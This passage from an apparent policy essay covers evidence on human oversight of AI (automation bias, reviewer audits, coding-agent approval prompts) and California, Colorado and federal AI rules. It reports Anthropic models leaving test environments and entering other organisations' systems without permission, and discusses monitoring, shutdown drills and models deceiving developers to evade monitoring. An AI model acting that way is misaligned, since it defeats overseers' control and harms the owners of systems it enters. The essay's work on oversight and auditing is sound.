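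Another mammography study measured where radiologists looked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers they found fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Bad advice seems to affect what people examine as well as how they weigh it, and a log showing that a radiologist opened the image would not show this change in where they looked.

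Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch AI errors. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* compares explanations about the particular image (local) with explanations of how the system works in general (global).

| | Physicians' accuracy with local explanations | With global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

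Local explanations made physicians trust the advice more quickly, whether or not it was right. If the AI is right nine times in ten, overall accuracy is about 86 per cent with local explanations and about 79 per cent with global ones. Patients would be better off with local explanations if the AI was right more than a quarter of the time. But a regulator who measured only how many AI errors physicians caught would slightly prefer global explanations, although physicians were not good at catching errors with either kind.

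Miliard's *JAMA research* describes a randomised test of systematically biased AI models on clinicians in more than a dozen American states. Explanations did not meaningfully protect the clinicians from the bias.

### People and machines together

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for human oversight. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The second is error detection, where the person must notice bad outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

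A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), used more than a hundred peer-reviewed studies to test whether people and AI perform better together than either does alone. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. There were gains in creative tasks and losses in decision tasks. Performance also fell where the AI was better than the people, but rose where it was not.

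The clinicians in the knee study did better with the AI than either did alone, so the average does not hold for every task. Oversight can also be useful without synergy. Suppose that officials are right 70 per cent of the time, a model 90 per cent and the two together 85 per cent. Together they do worse than the model alone but much better than the officials alone, so an agency that cannot legally automate its decisions fully would still gain from using the model.

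However, the meta-analysis is strong evidence against assuming that a reviewer makes a good system more accurate. As with Microsoft's diagnostic system, reviewers help only if they can recognise the few cases the machine gets wrong.

Earlier experiments on risk scores for criminal defendants suggest that people find catching AI errors difficult. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) summarises 2019 work by Green and Chen. Algorithmic advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but people judged its quality poorly and were typically wrong to depart from it. They also showed racial bias in how they used it.

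In experiments on simulated pretrial and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score led people to give risk more weight against other considerations, without their noticing. Counting caught errors would not reveal this effect, because even an accurate score can change how much weight a judge gives to risk.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

Green examined 41 policy documents that required or recommended human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions based "solely" on automation, some stated that officials must keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" oversight. Green found little evidence that people could perform the oversight that any of these documents called for.

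Green cites police in London who judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode algorithms, but frequently to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended for release. Those overrides may not all have been mistakes, because a judge may lawfully consider factors that the algorithm leaves out. However, judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is harder to defend.

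Green's more important argument is that ineffective oversight itself causes harm. It makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and when the system fails, it shifts the blame from the officials who bought the system to the employee who approved its output.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court worried about errors and bias in the tool, so it required a list of those concerns to accompany the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score has no purpose unless it changes some sentences, and that when it does, it exposes defendants to the flaws that worried the court. Judges' discretion solves this problem only if they can reliably correct those flaws.

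Green opposes letting government algorithms decide alone and proposes a control requirement on agencies that want to use them. An agency would have to justify in writing why it needs the algorithm, with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to rely on a human reviewer.

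### Interfaces, workload and training

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept much of this evidence but warn against giving up on oversight just because badly designed versions fail. People do catch errors in some settings. For example, Green mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

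Showing people less of the AI's advice is a promising change. The researchers in the knee study simulated withholding the AI's diagnosis for the 16 scans on which it was most likely to mislead. Cases of automation bias fell by 42 per cent, while useful corrections fell by only 3 per cent. But total errors fell by just 9 per cent, from 290 to 265. They picked the 16 scans using results from the same experiment, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is.

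*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found in a simulation that withholding doubtful predictions helped when people were better than the AI, but showing all of them worked better when the AI was better than people. A rule that always hid doubtful predictions could therefore increase errors as AI systems improved.

Another option is to make people form their own view before they see the AI's answer. Sterz and colleagues report that this partly reduces the answer's influence on them, though users like the system less. Reviewing this way also takes longer, so an employer has to provide the time.

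Workload affected how participants checked an AI's grading in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave small groups of experts in computer science and psychology a lecturer's task of checking an AI's marking of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, which left less than 15 seconds for each answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks. The study collected participants' opinions of these approaches in four workshops but did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

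The evidence is mixed on whether training helps reviewers catch AI errors. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who practised with a system's errors became better at detecting them. Green cites a review in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check. The kind of training may explain some of the difference, since people learn more from practice at finding errors than from a warning that errors exist. Seeing a few examples of wrong diagnoses was not enough for the clinicians in the knee study.

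In hiring, *Check the box!* (2023) found that decision quality depended on how intensively people verified the AI's suggestions, and that both the software and the organisation of the work mattered. But there is still little evidence for most remedies. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that the reviews it examined mostly recommended remedies without assessing how well they worked.

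The reply to Green therefore succeeds only in part. Better design can improve oversight, but a particular agency would still have to measure whether its reviewers catch enough errors.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues propose that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold. The overseer must have causal power, which is the ability to change the outcome. They must have epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know how to reduce it. They must have self-control, so that they can choose an action and carry it out. They must also have fitting intentions, which means they want to reduce the risk.

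All four conditions depend on the context and can be met to different degrees. A stop button may be enough for someone overseeing a factory robot, whereas a university admissions officer needs to be able to disregard a ranking. The table applies the conditions to an official who reviews benefit refusals.

| Condition | What a law can require | What someone has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A working override and the authority to use it | Whether overrides change the result or managers reverse them |
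| Epistemic access | The full file, information on known errors, and training | Whether the official recognises a wrong refusal |
| Self-control | Limits on caseload and shift length | Whether attention lasts until the end of the shift |
| Fitting intentions | No bonuses for speed, and no conflicting roles | How the official acts when agreeing would be easier |

A legislature can require causal power most directly, because an inspector can test the override. It can require conditions that make knowledge and self-control likely, but it cannot require knowledge and self-control themselves. A doctor who has 1.2 seconds to review an insurance claim plainly lacks the necessary knowledge, but a doctor who has five minutes may still lack it.

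Intentions are the hardest to regulate. Sterz and colleagues find that Article 14 contains little that directly addresses them, although fines give companies a reason to care. A law can still remove obvious conflicts. They give the example of a human resources manager who must correct unfair rankings but also invite only the best candidates. If the manager can correct unfairness only by inviting people the system ranks lower, the manager has a reason to leave the ranking alone.

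Having to explain a decision may make an official study the file more carefully. But if only overrides require written reasons, the requirement discourages disagreement, as with the hiring program.

Sterz and colleagues regard causal power, knowledge and self-control as the conditions of moral responsibility, so on their account someone who lacks any of them is not responsible for the outcome, even if that person signed the approval. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less causal connection to its crash than those who had a choice. The result concerns how responsible people feel and does not establish that a real choice would help them prevent more crashes.

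### Approval prompts in coding agents

AI coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, could provide evidence on a much larger scale than any laboratory. On cautious settings, the agent asks the user for approval before it changes a file or runs a command. Users can often switch off some or all of these prompts and interrupt the agent if they see a problem. The supplier can count how often users approve actions, switch off prompts and interrupt the agent, and track how these counts change as users gain experience.

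Suppose that new users approve 97% of prompts and seldom interrupt the agent, while experienced users have switched most prompts off but interrupt three times as often (the figures are invented). The experienced users have moved from approving each action to supervising the agent as it runs. The counts would be the same whether these users had learned where the agent goes wrong and decided to watch for that, or had tired of the prompts and now noticed problems only after the damage had begun.

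A high approval rate is just as ambiguous. If two commands in 100 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 98 per cent, but so does a reviewer who rejects two harmless commands and approves both harmful ones. The supplier's log shows the same approval rate for both reviewers, so distinguishing them requires establishing which commands were harmful.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because experienced users may give the agent harder work or use it on projects where mistakes are easy to undo, and people who had a bad experience may have stopped using it. A supplier could reduce this problem by following the same users on similar tasks, but it would still not know whether they had read the commands they approved.

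### Planted errors in airport baggage

Airport security uses a seeded-error test called threat image projection to check whether screeners are paying attention during ordinary work. Software adds the image of a weapon or a bomb to the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the system records a hit and reveals that the threat was artificial. If the screener clears it, the system records a miss and tells the screener.

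An auditor could test an official's review of AI decisions by slipping wrongly refused claims into the official's queue. If the official catches 140 of 200, the measured catch rate is 70 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about six percentage points, so the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 64 and 76 per cent.

Two hundred planted errors are enough to distinguish a competent reviewer from one who approves everything, but they are less useful for detecting a gradual decline. If the auditor repeats the test a year later, the difference between the two results has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a fall from 70 to 63 per cent could be chance. If ten officials see only 20 planted errors each, the margin for each official is about 20 points, which is too wide to justify disciplining anyone on the result alone.

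The auditor must also include claims for which the system's recommendation was correct, because an official who rejected every recommendation would catch all 200 errors. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. In psychology, signal detection theory distinguishes how well a person can tell good from bad and how readily they raise an alarm. The usual measure of the first is *d*′, which is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve.

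| | Errors caught | Correct decisions wrongly rejected | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 70% | 5% | 2.2 |
| Official B | 90% | 40% | 1.5 |

Official B catches more errors but is worse at telling them from correct decisions. An agency's choice between the two officials should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrongful refusal leaves a family without money and a false alarm wastes five minutes, B may still be the better reviewer.

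The catch rate can be misleading if the planted errors are unlike the system's real ones. Suppose that 150 of the planted errors were obvious, such as a refusal for lack of a document that is plainly in the file, and the official caught 130 of them. The other 50 were subtle, and the official caught ten. The overall rate is still 70 per cent. But if four fifths of the system's real errors are subtle, the official would catch about a third of all its real errors. Auditors should therefore copy errors that the system has actually made, though they can copy only those that somebody has found.

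Test results also depend on what officials know about the test. If they know that it takes place in the first week of March, they can be careful that week. They may also learn to recognise planted files by an unusual reference number or a claimant with no history. Unannounced tests throughout the year make the timing harder to predict, but frequent tests give officials much more reason to search for errors than they would otherwise have, for example if one file in 20 contains a planted error and only one in 1,000 contains a real one. If the agency stopped testing, officials would probably catch a smaller share of errors than the tests measured. This is a reason for an agency that can afford it to keep testing permanently.

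The auditor also has to remove each planted error before it takes effect. Benefit software can hold back a fictitious refusal, and a screener's supervisor can clear a bag that contains no bomb. But a false target planted in a live military system could kill someone if it were not removed. An army would have to run the test on simulated or past operations, where its officers would be more likely to know that no lives depended on their answers.

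## State laws on AI developers in California and Colorado

A benefits agency can plant errors in an official's queue because it knows what a wrongful refusal looks like. The developer of a large general-purpose AI model knows much less about what to look for if the law requires it to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with that aim, SB 1047, which combined a duty of care with several control requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Colorado enacted a duty of care concerning discrimination by AI the same year but repealed it before it took effect.

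### SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) initially covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, along with expensive modifications of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Critical harm also included deaths or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime.

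The bill's care standard required developers to "take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model" that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Its main control requirement was that they "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began. A full shutdown meant halting training and every copy or modified version of the model that the developer controlled. The bill did not define "promptly", but an inspector could have tested compliance by ordering a drill and timing it.

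A written safety and security protocol connected the two duties. The developer had to set out measures that would satisfy its duty of reasonable care if carried out, tests for dangerous capabilities, and the conditions under which it would shut a model down. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had met them. For example, a developer might have committed not to release a model that helped testers past a listed step in making a weapon in more than one in 100 attempts. An auditor could check the test results against that limit, although a court might later decide that the limit was too high.

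The developer would also have had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a redacted copy. From January 2026 it would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, and the state's attorney general could have demanded the full protocol and the auditor's report. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, would have started the audits in 2028.

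Enforcement depended largely on harm. The attorney general could seek a fine if a breach had caused injury or damage or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could be up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeated violation. Otherwise, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the remedy for a lack of reasonable care was a court order. A developer with no off switch would have been in breach from the first day of training, but until the breach caused harm or posed an imminent threat, the state could only have asked a judge to order the developer to build one.

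The bill listed considerations, none of them conclusive, for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care. These included the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similar models. As in *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could have treated the industry's practice as evidence and still found the whole industry careless.

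### The arguments over the bill

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that it mostly required safety tests the large companies had already promised to carry out. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version cited existing state law, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. The bill mainly added a way to enforce that care before anyone was hurt.

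Lawsuits for damages are a weak deterrent when the harm could exceed everything a company owns. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and its developer is worth $10 billion. Learned Hand's test would require precautions costing up to $100 million, the full expected loss. But the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million, and a purely self-interested company would spend no more than that on precautions.

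The developers' objections were aimed at different parts of the bill.

| Objection | Duty it attacked |
|---|---|
| A developer cannot foresee what others will do with modified versions of its model | Reasonable care |
| Nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for such models | Reasonable care |
| Programmers will not build on an open model that its maker can switch off | Full shutdown |
| The state should not prescribe safety procedures while the science is immature | Protocol and audits |
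| Congress should deal with risks to national security | Neither |

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made both complaints, about modified versions and about the off switch. The final text largely resolved the second, because a full shutdown covered only copies under the developer's control. This also left a gap, because once a company had published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone could run a copy that the off switch would not stop.

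The complaint about modified versions was stronger. According to thezvi, the original developer remained responsible for a version that someone else modified for less than $10 million. Although the company could not monitor all those customers, it could test before publication how much it would cost to remove the model's safeguards, and the bill required the company's protocol to address such modifications. If a developer found that the safeguards could be removed for $50,000, it could hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable.

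Anthropic initially objected to prescriptive enforcement before any harm had occurred, and preferred that the state hold companies responsible for the results. Amendments in August, among other changes, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care. Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI remained opposed and argued for federal rules.

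Newsom vetoed the bill more because of its scope than because of either duty. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" if smaller ones proved as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and he wanted regulation based on better evidence about how AI was developing.

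The point about smaller models is a reason to extend the bill, which most of its opponents would have opposed even more strongly. The point about settings applies mainly to the fixed requirements, since the bill required a developer to write a protocol and hire an auditor even if customers used its model only to draft emails. The duty of reasonable care already varies with the circumstances. Waiting for evidence is also risky. According to a warning quoted in a 2025 California Assembly analysis, early measures may prove unnecessary, but a sudden jump in capabilities could leave no time to introduce them.

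### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on a replacement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the new law, SB 53, adopted parts of the group's report, which recommended more disclosure. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against critical harm | None |
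| Shutdown | Developer must be able to halt the models it controls | None |
| Safety plan | Protocol written before training and published with redactions | Published framework, which the developer must follow |
| Outside audit | Every year | Developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
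| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, or 30 per cent for a repeated violation | $1 million per violation |

Both texts protected employees who report dangers. Another law firm, Goodwin (2025), says that SB 53 requires the most advanced developers to share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state. The most extensive duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

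SB 53 is easy to implement because it mainly requires a company to publish documents and set up a process for reporting incidents. Much of it is easy to audit, since anyone can check whether the framework is on the company's website. But the state cannot use SB 53 to stop a company from releasing a model merely because the model poses an unreasonable risk. Ordinary negligence law still applies to developers, though usually only after someone has been harmed.

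SB 53 comes closest to a binding limit on risk by requiring a developer to follow its own framework. A company that promises to withhold a model until it passes a particular test faces a fine if it releases the model before then, but it can avoid the fine by promising less. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can at least compare versions to see how much the commitments have weakened.

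SB 1047 and SB 53 define reportable incidents differently. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly covers events that have caused injury or death, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). If a model entered another organisation's database without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the event would probably fall outside SB 53's definition, although it would be a useful warning.

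### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It covered decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Only the attorney general could enforce it.

A bank that used software to refuse loans would have had to run a risk management programme, assess the software's impact and check for discrimination every year, and tell applicants that it was using the software. It would also have had to explain each refusal and let the applicant correct wrong data and appeal. The appeal would have had to allow human review "if technically feasible", except where an appeal would not be in the applicant's interest, for example because delay could endanger someone's life.

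The right of appeal required far less staff time than approving every decision. If the bank refused 10,000 loans and 5 per cent of those applicants appealed, the share that Cigna expected, reviewers would need 250 hours at half an hour per appeal. Reviewing every refusal at the same rate would take 5,000 hours. Reviewers would have time to be thorough with the appeals, but nobody would look again at the other 9,500 refusals, including those of applicants who did not suspect a mistake.

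### Presumptions of compliance

The act presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it had taken the listed steps and followed any further rules from the attorney general. The attorney general could still rebut the presumption by proving that the company had been careless. Colorado's presumption worked in the opposite direction from negligence per se, which lets a claimant use the breach of a statute to prove carelessness.

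This turns much of a care standard into a checklist. A compliance officer can schedule an impact assessment without being able to say what "reasonable care" requires. The attorney general can ask for the assessment before anyone has been harmed, and small companies avoid paying lawyers to predict how a court will rule. Some judgment was still required, because the risk management programme had to be reasonable in light of recognised guidance, such as the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST.

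The presumption also gives companies less reason to do anything that is not on the list. Suppose losing a discrimination case would cost a company $1 million, and a company relying on its general good conduct has a 40 per cent chance of losing one. Completing the listed steps costs $200,000 and cuts that chance to 10 per cent, an expected saving of $300,000, so the company completes them. Now suppose that for $50,000 it could also retest the software on its own applicants, which is not on the list but would prevent half the discrimination. Without a presumption, the retest might lower its chance of losing from 40 to 20 per cent, which is worth $200,000. With the presumption, the chance might fall only from 10 to 8 per cent, which is worth $20,000, and the company would skip the retest. These figures are invented, but any presumption strong enough to reassure companies has some of this effect.

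How much is lost depends on how readily courts let the attorney general rebut the presumption. If a company's own assessment showed that its software rejected qualified women at twice the rate of qualified men, and the company carried on anyway, the assessment would be strong evidence against it. The presumption would be harder to rebut if the company had assessed its software superficially and found nothing. A presumption therefore works best when the listed steps produce evidence of results, such as rejection rates for each group, as well as descriptions of procedures.

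A checklist also goes out of date. The attorney general's power to add requirements would have let Colorado update its list without new legislation, but companies would have lost some of the certainty they wanted. California's SB 1047 was looser: a good protocol would have counted in the developer's favour without creating a presumption of reasonable care.

### The repeal of Colorado's act

Colorado's act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the act drew industry criticism and a federal lawsuit, and Attorney General Phillip Weiser confirmed he would not enforce it that summer while the state prepared its replacement. President Trump had also issued an executive order challenging state AI laws.

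Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than two months before the old act was due to apply. According to Byte Back (2026), critics of the old act complained about its breadth, the burden on businesses and uncertainty about how to comply. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions, as background, the European agreement that month to delay the EU's AI Act.

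DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that Colorado's new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin notes that it also drops the impact assessments. Without the duty of care, companies no longer need a presumption that they met it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a person who was refused a job may not know enough about the software to bring a claim under them.

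Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the remaining requirements as a narrower set covering transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Colorado's legislators dropped the care standard but kept human review, which New York's legislators repealed while keeping the lists of software. Reviewing only appeals is also cheaper than what New York first required.

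Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes the law as covering automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. A company could argue that its software only informed a manager who decided independently, much as SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* describes these as clarifying the disclosure requirements, so they may not resolve whether such software is covered.

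The new law is due to take effect on the same day, unless a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. Colorado passed its first law on the subject in May 2024, and by December 2026 neither version had applied to any decision.

### The White House accord

While states were narrowing their laws, the federal government turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

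Mascellino describes four layers of control in the two-page text. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, including whether the models break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess it too. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

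The accord's outside auditor and internal checks resemble parts of SB 1047, which Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It contains no duty of reasonable care and, in Mascellino's account, no requirement for an off switch. A company that publicly promised an audit and never commissioned one might face a claim for misleading the public, but SB 1047 would have made the missing audit itself a breach. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026).

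The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The dates in the table come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who is on it, and whether it can stop a release |
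| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The contract, especially what the auditor may examine |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The published plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards and the first results |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping its promises | The minutes |

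A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract, because nobody has set a date by which the auditor must finish. The commitment to a board meeting is even weaker, since each company only "will aim to" hold one, according to the White House statement that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

### Auditing before the standards exist

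The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor who starts on 1 January could still do useful work, most simply by checking that the internal team exists, has access to unreleased models and reports to someone other than the manager responsible for the next launch. If SB 53 covers the company, the auditor could also compare the company's practices with its published framework.

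The auditor could then test the controls directly. One of the accord's aims is to keep models from entering technical systems in unintended ways, and the companies' own incidents provide realistic test cases. An auditor could replay the records of Anthropic's four cases through each company's monitoring software and see whether it raises an alarm. Staged break-ins, like the planted errors used in airport screening, would give a larger sample. If the software flagged 92 of 100, its true detection rate for break-ins of that kind would probably be between 87 and 97 per cent. The auditor could also order and time a shutdown drill, although the accord does not require one.

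These tests should cover models the company uses internally as well as those it sells, because the Anthropic cases began in evaluation environments. An auditor hired to review only released products would have missed them.

The auditor could not determine from any of these results whether the controls are good enough. Suppose a company's models carry out ten million tasks a year and try to enter an outside system in one task out of 100,000. Software with a 92 per cent detection rate would miss eight of those 100 attempts. Whether eight is acceptable depends on what the models could reach and how much damage they could do there. Auditors with the same evidence might disagree about whether to approve the controls.

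The minimum standards are supposed to settle that, but each company will set its own internally. A company that learned in January that its software catches 92 per cent of break-ins could set its minimum at 90. The company would find it harder to choose a convenient figure if it had to commit to one before seeing the results, or if the auditor published the results. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general read the report.
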